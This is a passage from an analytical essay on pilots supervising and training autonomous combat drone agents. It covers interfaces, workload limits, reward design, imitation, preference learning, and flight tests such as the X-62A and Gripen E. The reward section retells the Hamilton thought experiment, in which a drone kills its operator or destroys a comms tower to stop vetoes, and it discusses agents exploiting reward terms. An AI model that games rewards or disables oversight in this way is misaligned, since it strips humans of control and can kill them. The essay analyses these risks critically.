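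The agent acknowledges the order by repeating it in its own terms and drawing the rectangle on the pilot's map. Replying only "received" would show that the message had arrived, but not that the agent had understood it. Air traffic controllers make pilots read back clearances for the same reason. This is the easiest time for the pilot to correct a mistake, because a wrong rectangle does no harm until an aircraft flies to it.

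Next the agent proposes a plan. Its sensor covers a strip 10 miles wide, so it needs two passes of 30 miles. At 400 knots they take nine minutes, plus the turn. The pilot sees the route, the finishing time and the fuel left at the end, but also needs to see what the plan will miss. For example, a ridge might hide part of the northern strip, so the agent estimates that it will cover only 90% of the area. A pilot who mainly cares about the road behind that ridge can then change the route. Without the warning, the pilot would later read "no vehicles found" and assume the agent had searched the whole area.

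Under management by consent, the agent waits for the pilot to say yes before it acts. Under management by exception, it goes ahead after, say, ten seconds unless the pilot says no. The second method saves the pilot a button press, but it depends on the link between them. If the link fails during those ten seconds, the agent can't tell whether the pilot agreed silently or sent an objection that never arrived. That hardly matters for a search over empty desert, but it might for a route close to a border, so there the agent should wait for a yes.

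Once the search begins, the pilot should be able to look away. The agent reports if it finds something, is running late or is about to reach a limit. The pilot can pause, move or cancel the search at any time. To do so sensibly, the pilot needs to know where the drone is, what it has already covered, how much fuel it has and what it will do next. A video feed from the drone would show very little of this and take a lot of watching.

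Six minutes in, the drone passes behind the ridge and the link drops, so the pilot can no longer step in. Following the rule from the briefing, the agent continues the search for five minutes, then climbs to a height that nobody else is using and flies to a meeting point. Łysoń expects something similar of real CCA, which would probably keep flying safely and carry out some earlier instructions but would receive no new orders or target data. Knowing the rule protects the pilot during this period. The display should show the rule, a running clock and an estimate of the drone's current position, so that the lead doesn't turn the formation into the drone's path.

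When the link returns, pilot and agent first have to establish which order is in force, because the pilot may have cancelled the search while the agent was out of contact. The agent reports the last order it received, the area it covered and what it found, and the pilot confirms or replaces the order. Then the agent asks to rejoin. The pilot checks that the two aircraft's data on each other's positions match, then either approves or sends the drone to wait a few miles away.

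The pilot has made perhaps five short decisions. Each depended on the screen showing the right item at the right moment, and designing for that is harder than adding a "search" button.

### Tablets, voice and displays

So far, pilots have usually directed the aircraft through a tablet or touchscreen. On the October 2025 flight, the F-22 pilot used a tablet together with GRACE, a computing module meant to make it easier to add new software to the F-22, according to a release quoted in TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. A tablet lets engineers try a new layout without rebuilding the cockpit, which is a large advantage while nobody knows what the layout should be. An executive quoted by Lockheed Martin (2025) called the interfaces "simple and intuitive", but this is the maker's description of its own product. A measurement of how long pilots took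 to give an order would be better evidence.

Touchscreens suit calm flight. In a 7 g turn, a four-kilogram arm feels as if it weighs 28 kilograms, which makes it hard to hit a small icon. The pilot also has to look down when doing so is most dangerous. Switches on the stick and throttle avoid both problems, but their number is limited, and they work better for choosing from a short list of plays than for drawing a rectangle.

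Voice keeps the hands and eyes free and is how pilots already direct human wingmen. Speech recognition has become very good, but g-forces and an oxygen mask change how a pilot sounds, and the radio is often busy. Correcting a misheard order also takes a second exchange. A sensible design would probably let the pilot call a play by voice or with a switch, check on a display what the agent understood, and use the touchscreen to shape a plan when there is time.

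### How many aircraft one pilot can direct

The incentive to add aircraft is strong. An F-22 carries six AIM-120 missiles internally, and the Fury should eventually carry up to four. Łysoń calculates that an F-22 pilot with two Furies would command 14 of these missiles, over 130% more, with no extra pilot. A human must still decide to fire each one, so adding missiles also adds work.

Robotics researchers, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich among them, estimate the limit with a measure called fan-out. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the human needs to give it the next order. The number of machines one person can handle is then

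neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

If an agent can run alone for four minutes and each exchange with it takes 40 seconds, a person who does nothing else can manage 240 ÷ 40 + 1, or seven, aircraft. A fighter pilot who can spare only a quarter of the time has 70 seconds in each 280-second cycle, which is enough for one aircraft and most of the exchange with a second.

The formula also overestimates capacity because it leaves out waiting. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), added the time that aircraft wait while the operator deals with others, works out what is happening or fails to notice that anything needs doing. This lowered their estimates of capacity by up to 67%. The largest cause was loss of situation awareness, meaning that the operator no longer had an accurate picture of events. With management by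 exception the drop was smaller, at 36%, but an operator with few approvals to give can still miss an important one.

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent targets. With 16 missiles, the operators' performance and awareness of the situation became significantly worse. The results also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that performance drops sharply once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

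This doesn't show that a pilot can direct 12 CCA in combat, because the participants sat at a console, their missiles were highly automated, and nobody was shooting at them. The 70% threshold is the more useful finding, because a fighter pilot in combat may be near it before the first drone requests input. Better agents reduce the pilot's workload, since they can work alone for longer and ask better questions, but the pilot's other duties stay the same.

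The teams that air forces have flown are much more modest. The F-22 pilot directed one YFQ-44A, and the Iowa battle manager directed two jets. In a 2025 test, an F-16C and an F-15E each directed two XQ-58A Valkyries, a smaller uncrewed jet. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* credits that flight with "reducing pilot workload". Whether workload falls depends on the comparison, because directing two drones is less work than flying them by hand but more work than having no drones.

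Grouping agents could let a pilot manage more of them. If several agents share one order, the pilot's routine work depends on the number of groups rather than the number of aircraft. But problems tend to affect one aircraft at a time. If one of four drones loses a sensor, the pilot has to think about that drone and whether the other three can still do the job.

### Is the pilot too slow?

A common objection is that combat will move too fast for the human to keep up. Two jets flying at each other at 600 knots each close the distance at 20 nautical miles a minute, so the enemy gets more than three miles nearer in the ten seconds a pilot might take to approve an action. If eight drones need approval at once and each answer takes ten seconds, the last drone waits 80 seconds, and the enemy gets almost 27 miles closer. An opponent whose machines don't need approval will have acted long before then.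 On this view, a force that insists on approvals will lose to one that doesn't.

The objection is correct for close manoeuvring, because no pilot can approve each turn of a dogfight. No current CCA scheme requires this. The pilot instead sets the task and leaves the manoeuvres to the agent.

The argument from speed is weaker for decisions that come earlier. Fights beyond visual range can take minutes to develop, and many of the important choices, such as whether to engage at all, come before time is short. A pilot can also settle dozens of later questions in advance with one instruction, such as "Defend this area until I call you back, and don't cross this line." A queue of eight drones waiting for approval is mostly a sign of bad design, because the pilot could have approved one plan for the group.

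Deciding in advance carries a risk that its supporters tend to overlook. The pilot approves a category of actions before knowing which of them will arise, and the situation may change before the agent acts. The risk is small for a search, but for a weapon it is the reason to keep a human decision close to the moment of release, even though waiting for that decision will sometimes mean losing the shot. Speed is also less valuable when the agent is wrong, since a fast attack on a friendly aircraft leaves nobody time to stop it.

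A fast tempo still leaves the pilot a role, but it limits which decisions the pilot can really make. Requiring the pilot's approval is dangerous when there is enough time to press "approve" but not enough to think about the decision, because the approval then adds delay without adding judgement.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

The hopeful model for these teams is the centaur, a term taken from chess, where humans working with computers once beat both unaided humans and unaided computers. *Centaur Warfighting* (2016), by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, applies the idea to war. The machine contributes speed and precision, and the human contributes judgement.

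In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke argue that humans in future teams are more likely to work under the control, supervision or command of an AI than to direct it. They compare these teams to the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. They note that AI has advanced quickly at the mental work of war, such as assessing information and choosing a course of action, while robots still struggle with physical work in cluttered places. If machines are better at the mental work and people are better at the physical work, they argue, an efficient army will let the machines do the thinking.

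Developments in chess have since supported their view. The best programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing, and overruling one is usually a mistake.

The physical half of the argument fits infantry much better than aviation. Machines already fly very well, so an air force that trusted the AI to command would have little reason to keep a human in the formation. If minotaur teams, with the AI in command, do appear in air combat, the AI will probably direct pilots through the cockpit display. An agent with a better view of the battle might propose a target, a route and a time, and give the pilot five seconds to agree. The pilot would formally remain in command, but if the pilot can't check the agent's options and almost always accepts them, the agent is in practice directing the pilot. It might also openly order the lead pilot to turn or withdraw.

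An agent can influence a pilot's decision by choosing which options to present, but the pilot remains in command only if they can ask for others. Staff officers influence generals in the same way, and a general can send them back to find another option. A pilot needs time to do this, and a display that shows what the agent rejected as well as what it chose.

Another reply is that machines already direct pilots, and rightly, because this makes passengers safer. When two airliners come dangerously close, a collision-avoidance system tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, and for a few seconds the pilots are part of a minotaur. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend although their system was telling them to climb. The other aircraft was also descending, as its own system had instructed, and the collision killed 71 people. Under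 international rules, crews must now follow the system even if a controller contradicts it.

That example supports letting a machine give directions in a narrow job with an agreed goal, where engineers can test its advice thoroughly, but not letting an agent decide which risks a human pilot should run. Similarly, the rules of chess settle what counts as winning, whereas in war a flight lead may have to decide that a target is no longer worth attacking because something has changed on the ground. An agent could help with that decision, but a high score in air combat wouldn't show that it was good at such decisions.

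Sparrow and Henschke's warning is therefore most useful when applied to particular decisions. An agent may reasonably command an evasive turn and, within the same minute, leave the choice of mission to the pilot. The cases in between, where the pilot approves the agent's plans, are harder to judge. The number of interventions on the October flight, which the Air Force did not release, would help. A pilot who never rejects a plan may have an excellent agent or may have stopped checking, and an evaluator would have to include some bad plans to find out which.

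## Teaching the agent before it flies

When a flight lead orders a search or an attack, the agent carries it out using the behaviour it learned on the ground. Pilots can shape that behaviour by helping to write rules, saying what the agent should be rewarded for, flying manoeuvres for it to copy, or choosing the better of two manoeuvres it has flown. Engineers often combine these methods because each draws on a different ability. A pilot may be able to fly a manoeuvre well but not explain it, or explain it but not know how many points it should earn.

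### Rules

The oldest method is to ask pilots what they do and write down their answers as instructions. A behaviour tree puts these instructions in order of priority. Several times a second, the program checks whether a collision is close, then whether a missile is approaching, then whether fuel is low, and acts on the first condition that holds. It continues the attack only if nothing more urgent applies.

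*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) describes a Brazilian Air Force research environment that uses such trees. Its simulator models aircraft, radars, data links and missiles, and each simulated fighter has branches for avoiding collisions, reacting to threats, returning to base, patrolling and flying in formation. To train an agent, the researchers replaced only the branch that handles engagements with enemy fighters, while the other branches kept running unchanged and could still take over.

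This arrangement keeps most of the system readable. A pilot who dislikes how the aircraft returns to base can point to the branch responsible, and an engineer can change it without retraining anything.

Rules fail in situations nobody thought of. Suppose one rule tells the agent to turn away from a missile and another tells it never to cross a border. If the missile arrives from the friendly side, the rules conflict, and their order in the tree determines whether the agent risks the aircraft or a diplomatic incident. Ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, and no pilot will review them all. Pilots also leave things out. An instructor explaining formation flying may forget to mention a glance at the lead's wingtip because they have done it without thinking for 15 years.

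### Rewards

Pilots who can't list the right action for every situation may still be able to describe a good outcome. Engineers turn the description into a reward, and reinforcement learning searches for the policy π with the highest expected total:

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive moments, and E means the average over many simulated flights. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and one decision a second, a reward five minutes away counts for about 5% as much as an immediate one. Fights beyond visual range can last that long, so the choice of γ affects how readily the agent gives up early rewards for later ones.

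Pilots tend to think in priorities, but a reward function adds every outcome into one score, so its designers have to choose how many points each outcome is worth. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains separate policies for engaging, attacking and defending. The engaging policy loses 5 points if the aircraft crashes or the enemy destroys it, and 0.1 points for every shot it fires. Losing the aircraft therefore counts as much as firing 50 shots, a ratio few pilots would ever state.

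Designers also have to decide how much to reward an agent during a fight. An agent rewarded only for the final result has little to learn from, because nearly all its early attempts fail. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) therefore combines three scores. The result, plus or minus 1,000 points, has a weight of 0.3, so a win adds 300 points. A score for holding a good position has a weight of 0.4, and a penalty that teaches the agent to evade missiles has a weight of 0.3. If the position score were 1 at every step, 750 steps in a good position would add as many points as a win, and an agent could gain points by prolonging a fight that it should finish.

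In a 2023 project on jamming enemy radar, Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa rewarded their AI agents mainly for mission success and gave few rewards for intermediate steps (DefenseMirror, *Lockheed Martin and University of Iowa Demonstrate AI-Enabled Uncrewed Aircraft*, 2023). This gives agents fewer ways to earn rewards without helping the mission, but it also gives pilots less say in how the agents succeed.

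In the Brazilian work, the main choice was whether to reward each aircraft or the team. In preliminary trials, agents with individual rewards pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered. Dantas and colleagues then used a team reward based on every pair of friendly and enemy aircraft. For each pair, the program measures how far the enemy's nose points away from the friendly jet, subtracts how far the friendly jet's nose points away from the enemy, and divides the result by 180 degrees. A friendly jet that points straight at an enemy whose nose is 90 degrees off scores 0.5. The program averages these scores and adds a term for having enough speed to exploit a good angle.

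The agents trained in fights between two pairs of simulated F-16s, starting 20 to 60 nautical miles apart. The researchers compared four learning algorithms, running each five times for 500,000 steps. The best took six to seven hours per run. Brazilian fighter pilots then watched recordings of its fights and recognised mutual support, coordinated manoeuvres and adaptive targeting from their own training, although nobody had programmed the agents to cooperate.

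The study is fair evidence that a team reward can produce flying that looks cooperative to pilots, but weaker evidence that the tactics would work. It reports rewards and the length of fights but not how many the agents won, and the reward includes nothing for destroying an enemy. The fights took place at a constant height. The opponents followed fixed rules, so the agents may have learned to beat those particular rules. The pilots gave their opinions after training, so their judgement didn't shape the agents.

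The agents' partners were also unlike the human flight lead a CCA has to follow. In one version of the task, the learning agent led a wingman that followed programmed rules, and in the other, both aircraft ran the same policy. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Micah Carroll and colleagues found that agents that had practised a cooperative cooking game with copies of themselves did much worse with human partners.

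In 2023, Col. Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described a thought experiment about an extreme case of bad rewards. A drone earns points for destroying missile sites, but its operator sometimes forbids an attack. The drone kills the operator to stop the vetoes. When its designers penalise it for that, it destroys the communications tower instead. Nobody had run such a simulation, though some news reports presented the story as a real test, and Hamilton said he had misspoken.

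The logic of the story is sound. If a destroyed site earns 10 points and an obeyed veto earns nothing, every veto lowers the total, and a policy that prevents vetoes scores higher. But an agent could learn this only in a simulator where it could attack the operator or the tower, and where such an attack stopped the vetoes. Awarding 10 points for an obeyed veto as well would remove the incentive to prevent one, but it might also teach the agent to propose bad targets and collect points when the operator rejects them.

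### Imitation

Some skills are easier to demonstrate than to score. In the simplest form of imitation learning, known as behaviour cloning, a pilot flies the manoeuvre many times, and engineers record each situation s with the action a that the pilot took. Training then adjusts the policy to minimise the average squared difference between its action and the pilot's:

L(π) = average of (π(s) − a)²

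Dantas and colleagues used this method for the pop-up attack, in which an aircraft approaches at low altitude, climbs, rolls and dives at a ground target. A Brazilian Air Force pilot flew it 30 times in an F-16 simulator. The researchers trained several neural networks to predict the pilot's pitch, roll and throttle commands, and kept 30% of the recordings for testing.

The best network used the last five moments of flight. It accounted for 97% of the variation in the pilot's commands when given 16 measurements, including speeds and accelerations. With only the seven that instruments report directly, the figure fell to 67%. A simpler network without memory fell from 73% to 32%. A short memory evidently helps when data are missing, because a network can use several readings to estimate how fast something is changing.

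Thirty flights is a small sample, so the researchers also generated artificial ones. Adding 60 of these raised the simple network's score from 32% to 46% when it had only the seven basic measurements. With the full set of measurements, artificial flights made every network worse.

The scores measure how well the policy predicts what the pilot did next in a recorded flight, which is much easier than flying. A wrong prediction doesn't change the recording, so the next prediction still starts from where the pilot actually was. When the policy is in control, its errors affect where the aircraft goes and may take it to places the pilot never visited. All 30 recordings began from the same starting point, so they contain little about how to recover from a bad position. A policy with a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps.

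A policy that copies an expert accurately on recordings can still fail when it flies. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a policy to fly a small simulated drone through forests by copying about 5.5 million frames of expert flight. The expert was not a human pilot but a planning program with information the policy did not have. The policy's typical error was 0.02 metres per second on recordings it had not seen, but it failed all 60 of its missions when it controlled the drone.

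To find out why, Lee swapped parts of the policy's input. Replacing the camera image or the destination with one from another flight changed the policy's command by only 0.01 metres per second, while replacing its record of the previous command changed it by 0.85. The policy had learned to copy its last command. This works very well on recordings, because an expert's commands change little from one moment to the next, but it works very badly for avoiding obstacles such as trees.

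A remedy called DAgger lets the learner fly, and the expert then says what the learner should have done in the situations it reached. A pilot's overrides can supply similar lessons. In Lee's experiment, one round raised the success rate from zero to 21%, but further rounds brought no improvement. Adding run-time assurance with a memory of nearby obstacles then raised success to 52% without retraining the policy. It also cut crashes from 72% to 22% of missions, but timeouts rose from 3% to 23%.

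A forest drone is very different from a fighter, and a pilot's recordings might contain more variety than a planner's. But the result is a good reason to distrust any report that an agent "matches" a pilot if the only evidence is recordings. Even a perfect copy would inherit the pilot's limits, including habits that exist only because a human body can't take more than about 9 g.

### Choices between two manoeuvres

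Pilots can often recognise good flying without being able to explain or demonstrate it. In preference learning, the agent flies a manoeuvre twice, the pilot watches both versions and picks the better one, and a training program looks for a reward that would explain many such choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent on that reward. The usual model of a choice between versions A and B, with total rewards R_A and R_B, is

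P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))).

The probability is 0.5 if the totals are equal and about 0.88 if A scores 2 points more than B. Because it stays below 1, the model allows for a pilot who is occasionally careless or unsure.

If a wingman should stay 2 km from its lead, engineers can score each second as minus the error in kilometres, so a second at exactly 2 km earns 0 and a second at 2.1 km earns −0.1. The flaw is that the score doesn't depend on direction, so a wingman 2 km straight ahead of its lead also earns 0.

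In clip A, the agent spends a minute behind and to the right of the lead, with an average error of 50 metres, and scores −3. In clip B, it stays exactly 2 km away but moves from 30 degrees right of the lead's nose to 30 degrees left, and scores 0. The reward therefore ranks B higher, and by the formula, a pilot has only about a 5% chance of preferring A. Real pilots would nearly always choose A, because in B the agent crosses the lead's line of fire.

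A reward based on distance alone could explain that choice only by favouring sloppy spacing. Comparisons between tidy and sloppy flying in the same position would soon rule this out, so the program needs another term. Suppose it subtracts 0.5 points for each second the wingman spends within 5 degrees of the lead's nose. Moving at a steady rate, the wingman in clip B spends ten seconds there, so its total falls to −5. Clip A still scores −3, so it is now 2 points ahead, and the predicted chance of choosing A rises to 0.88.

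One pair of clips doesn't show which behavior the pilot disliked, because the wingman in B was also in front of the lead and moving sideways. Engineers can add a clip in which it stays in front but well off to one side, and another in which it crosses behind the lead's tail. If pilots accept both, crossing the nose is the likely fault. The program can learn this only if its measurements include the wingman's bearing from the lead; without that, even 1,000 correct choices by the pilot may not teach it the rule.

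Gaps like this occur in real reward designs. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) describes a reward for a simulated fast jet that had to turn and follow another. The reward subtracts points for distance, closing speed and failure to match the other jet's bank. Taken literally, it is highest when both jets are in the same place. This is harmless when the other jet is only a reference in a simulator, but the same reward would be a poor choice for a CCA.

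The best recent evidence on learning from human choices comes from *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025), in which a person compared pairs of short simulated clips of a drone flying vertical loops. Collecting 1,000 usable choices and training the policy took four hours and 43 minutes. The policy then flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. The method also taught the drone a vertical figure of eight for which nobody had written a reward.

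The researchers also checked the choices against a hand-written reward for the loops. Excluding ties, the two agreed only 60.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The person making the choices had written the reward, so misunderstanding the task can't explain the disagreement. The figure may make hand-written rewards look worse than they are, because the program selected many pairs on which its own reward models disagreed, and these were probably harder than average. A policy trained on the hand-written reward also flew the loops successfully.

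Preferences have limitations too. Merk and colleagues note that a person watching a clip sees the shape of a manoeuvre but not how much energy it uses, and may judge it differently from another angle. The formula also depends only on the difference between two totals, so a pilot who picks the less dangerous of two dangerous passes tells the program which is better, but not that both are unacceptable.

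Comparisons also take a lot of time. Watching 1,000 pairs of one-minute clips at normal speed takes 33 hours. Bewley and colleagues instead used simulated judges, which chose according to a hidden reward. With 1,000 choices, an agent using a neural network as its learned reward typically followed the other jet as well as one trained directly on the hidden reward. Performance held up well until about 20% of the choices were wrong. But the simulated judges followed the same formula that the program assumed, and nobody knows how closely fighter pilots' choices would fit it.

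No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained an air combat agent on fighter pilots' choices. *A preference-based Reinforcement Learning method of maneuver decision-making in air combat* (2026) calculates its "preferences" from the outcomes of simulated fights, not from pilots' choices. Its agents won more than half their fights and rarely crashed, but this shows only that comparisons can help to balance a reward. Air forces may have trained agents on pilots' choices in secret, but the public evidence for teaching a wingman this way still comes from work with small drones and simulated judges.

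### From the simulator to the Gripen E

In August 2020, a reinforcement learning agent from Heron Systems beat a human pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. Other agents have since beaten people, including one in *Decision-making and confrontation in close-range air combat* (2025) that won more than 75% of its simulated fights against humans. The AlphaDogfight simulator gave Heron's agent its opponent's exact position, which no real aircraft gets.

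A simulator can be wrong about the aircraft, its sensors or its opponents. For example, it may leave out the delay between a command and the aircraft's response. Lee found that even a simulated drone took 0.24 seconds to begin responding to a new speed command, and then responded gradually. An agent that had practised with instant responses would keep correcting errors that its earlier commands were already fixing. Engineers often vary the delay, weight, wind and sensor noise from one training flight to the next, so that the agent can't depend on a single value for any of them.

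Opponents are harder to vary sensibly. In self-play, an agent fights copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. This guards against the weakness in the Brazilian agents' training, where opponents never adapted. But every copy has learned in the same simulator and may not behave like a human enemy.

One cautious way to move an agent out of the simulator is to have a human pilot fly its commands. In the 2023 jamming project, pilots in two L-29 jets followed headings, heights and speeds from the agents, and could stop whenever they felt unsafe. DefenseMirror reports that on the first day the agents positioned the jets so well between a fighter and a radar that the radar never tracked the fighter. This tested the agents' decisions on real aircraft, but the pilots may have corrected for awkward commands without anyone noticing.

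Sweden went further with Saab's Gripen E. In Project Beyond, Saab worked with Helsing, a German defence firm whose agent, Centaur, learned through self-play, according to Helsing (2025). Nilsson (2025), who heads advanced programmes at Saab's aircraft business, said the aim was to develop an agent in less than six months, connect it to the Gripen's simulators and then fly it in an ordinary production aircraft. Janes reports that the companies first briefed outsiders on the project in November 2024, about six months before the first flight. They had announced their partnership in 2023, so it is hard to tell from outside when work on the agent began.

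Centaur first flew on 28 May 2025, and Saab (2025) counts three flights in the initial series. With control of the aircraft, Centaur manoeuvred in a simulated fight beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. According to Nordic Defence Sector, a safety pilot was aboard and a second Gripen with its own pilot played the enemy. The human opponent may have taken part only once. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* (2025) describes the first two flights as "conducted via a simulator" and the third as a contest with a crewed Gripen D. Centaur may have flown the real aircraft against simulated enemies at first, which would fit both accounts.

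The Gripen's design made the short timetable easier to meet. Its mission software is separate from the software that keeps the aircraft flying, so engineers could add an agent without altering flight control. In a fight beyond visual range, the existing system can also do much of the fine control, leaving the agent to choose where to go and when to shoot. This narrows the gap between simulation and flight in handling, but less so in sensing, because a real radar can lose a target or report it late.

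In November 2026, Saab disclosed that it had also been flying its own agents. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reports that the company had tested them aboard a Gripen E for around two years, on tasks such as assessing an area, denying it to an enemy and judging the damage after an attack. The earliest tests would therefore predate Centaur's first flight. Later that month, Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported Saab's announcement that one of its agents had controlled the aircraft in beyond-visual-range combat trials.

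Nilsson told journalists that the agents were ready for operational use, and that the remaining obstacle was how quickly the Swedish armed forces could absorb them. The flights show that agents trained in simulation can control a production fighter, but they are much weaker evidence that the agents are ready for operational use. Saab's announcement doesn't give the number of engagements, the win rate or how many times a pilot had to step in. It also doesn't explain what part pilots played in the training, beyond describing how the agents learned from continuous evaluation against "defined objectives".

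Saab expects to train agents much faster. According to AIN, its new facility in Linköping, with 1,152 Nvidia processors, can run a one-hour flight test a billion times in an hour, up from 1,200 times on its older computers. A million hours of simulated flying would take less than four seconds at that rate, compared with about five weeks before.

That speed makes it practical to try many rewards and compare the agents that result. It doesn't make the simulated radar more accurate or help pilots compare clips faster, and a policy that exploits a mistake in the simulator will learn to exploit it more thoroughly.

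## Correcting the agent in the air and after landing

An agent that did well in simulation will still make new mistakes in the air. The pilot can stop one with an override or a new order. But the agent's policy is usually fixed in flight, so it doesn't learn from the correction until somebody records what happened, finds out why and changes the software.

Pilots may find this hard to remember because a human wingman who hears "You're too close, back off" gets an order and a lesson at once. Giving an agent the order takes a second, but the lesson has to pass through a chain of people, most of whom weren't in the air when the mistake happened.

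### The X-62A

The X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California, has the best public record of this work. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, and an agent can send it commands much as it would to a simulator. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the safety pilots aboard can disconnect the agent independently. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the front seat during a simulated fight. Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

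Agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme first flew the jet in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Kohler and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) report that by September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* adds that the flights took place in three test windows, during which engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily.

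That comes to nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so much of the correcting took place on the ground. The line count is a poor measure of how much the agents improved, because it can include interfaces and safety checks, and because engineers can retrain a neural network without changing any code.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then flew offensive ones and finally nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were a little over a second from collision. A pilot needs a few tenths of a second just to react, so the safety pilot's switch could not have been the only protection. The agents also had "safety trips", automatic limits meant to prevent collisions, dangerous manoeuvres and improper use of weapons.

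The safety pilots never had to use the switch during these dogfights, and a speaker in DARPA's video said that the agents broke none of the training rules. This is good evidence that a learned policy can fly close to another aircraft safely under test conditions. The evidence would be stronger with a count of how often the automatic limits were triggered, or how often pilots took over on the other flights. The Pentagon didn't tell DefenseScoop who won the dogfights.

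### From an override to a new version

According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, pilots on early X-62A flights found that the company's agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot.

The pilot has to notice a mistake and decide whether to intervene. Test teams make part of this decision in advance. On the X-62A, the criteria for stopping a fight included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a separation of at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft. An agent can approach another aircraft too fast without breaking either limit, so the pilot still has to use judgement. Pilots often wait too long, hoping that the agent will correct itself. Judging when to intervene is harder for a flight lead than for a safety pilot, because a CCA may be 20 miles away and the lead sees only what the display shows.

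The pilot then marks the moment with a button or a few words on the cockpit recorder. The aircraft should save what the agent sensed, what it commanded and which version of the software was running, but it can't save the pilot's reason for taking over. Suppose the log shows that the pilot took over at 14:32 with an opponent 1,200 feet ahead. An engineer may conclude that the agent was too close, when the pilot took over because of a third aircraft.

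At the debrief, pilots and engineers decide whether the agent made a mistake. Shield AI says its debriefs covered whether the agent made the right decisions at the right time, how it responded to unpredictable opponents, and whether pilots could anticipate what it would do. The danger is that people treat every surprise as a fault, or that the most senior pilot's taste becomes the standard. In the gunshot case, the pilots complained but also proposed a rule of thumb that tied the agent's closing speed to its distance from the target.

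Engineers, usually the vendor's, then look for the cause. An agent might close too fast because its reward favours quick kills, because the simulated jet slows down more easily than the real one, or because its range measurements arrive late. If the simulator is wrong and the engineers change the reward instead, the agent may behave better in that situation, but the fault remains. The cause may also lie outside the agent. General Atomics traced April's YFQ-42A crash to the autopilot.

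Lockheed Martin worked on this problem in a project called Have Remy. Defense One (2026) reported that in late 2025 its agent flew the X-62A and evaded a simulated surface-to-air missile without input from the pilot. Students at the Test Pilot School helped define the scenario and shape the training. According to The Aviationist (2026), they also gave feedback on monitoring algorithms that compare how an agent behaves in flight with how it behaved in simulation. These algorithms can reveal a fault that no pilot has noticed, but they can't determine whether a difference matters. Engineers used the flights to make the simulation match reality more closely.

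Next the engineers choose what to change. For the gunshot problem, they could put a hard limit on closing speed outside the policy. This is quick, but the policy will keep commanding speeds above the limit. Alternatively, they could retrain the policy after penalising fast closing in the reward, adding recordings of pilots closing properly, or repairing the simulator. Shield AI says its engineers built the pilots' rule into training as a constraint, and that precision and safety improved immediately in later tests. The company gives no figures for the improvement, but the example shows a pilot's remark leading to a lasting correction.

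Then the new version has to pass its tests again. Shield AI tests first in simulation, then on real aircraft hardware on the ground, and finally in supervised flight. Its agents had to score kills in more than 90% of offensive matches and die in fewer than 10% of defensive ones. An agent can meet these thresholds even if a fix has broken something else. For example, a limit on closing speed could make the agent worse at chasing a fleeing opponent.

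Suppose the old version wins 90% of 1,000 simulated fights, of which 50 are chases. The new version wins 92% of the other 950 but only 60% of the chases. Its overall score rises to 90.4%, and a team that looks only at that number will approve an agent that has become much worse at chasing. The team should rerun every kind of situation that the old version could handle and compare the results for each kind separately. It should also add each mistake found in flight to the test set, since a later change may bring it back.

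Someone other than the vendor should decide whether to release the new version, because the vendor wants the problem to be over. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that in December 2022 engineers on the X-62A swapped one agent for another in minutes, and that one team could update its agents with flight data and fly them again within hours. An official credited the jet's safety trip system for this speed. A squadron flying CCA has no safety pilots aboard its drones, so it can't assume that an update is fit for service just because a test team could fly it within hours. It also needs to tell its pilots what has changed, or a flight lead will keep compensating for a habit the agent no longer has.

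### More jets for testing

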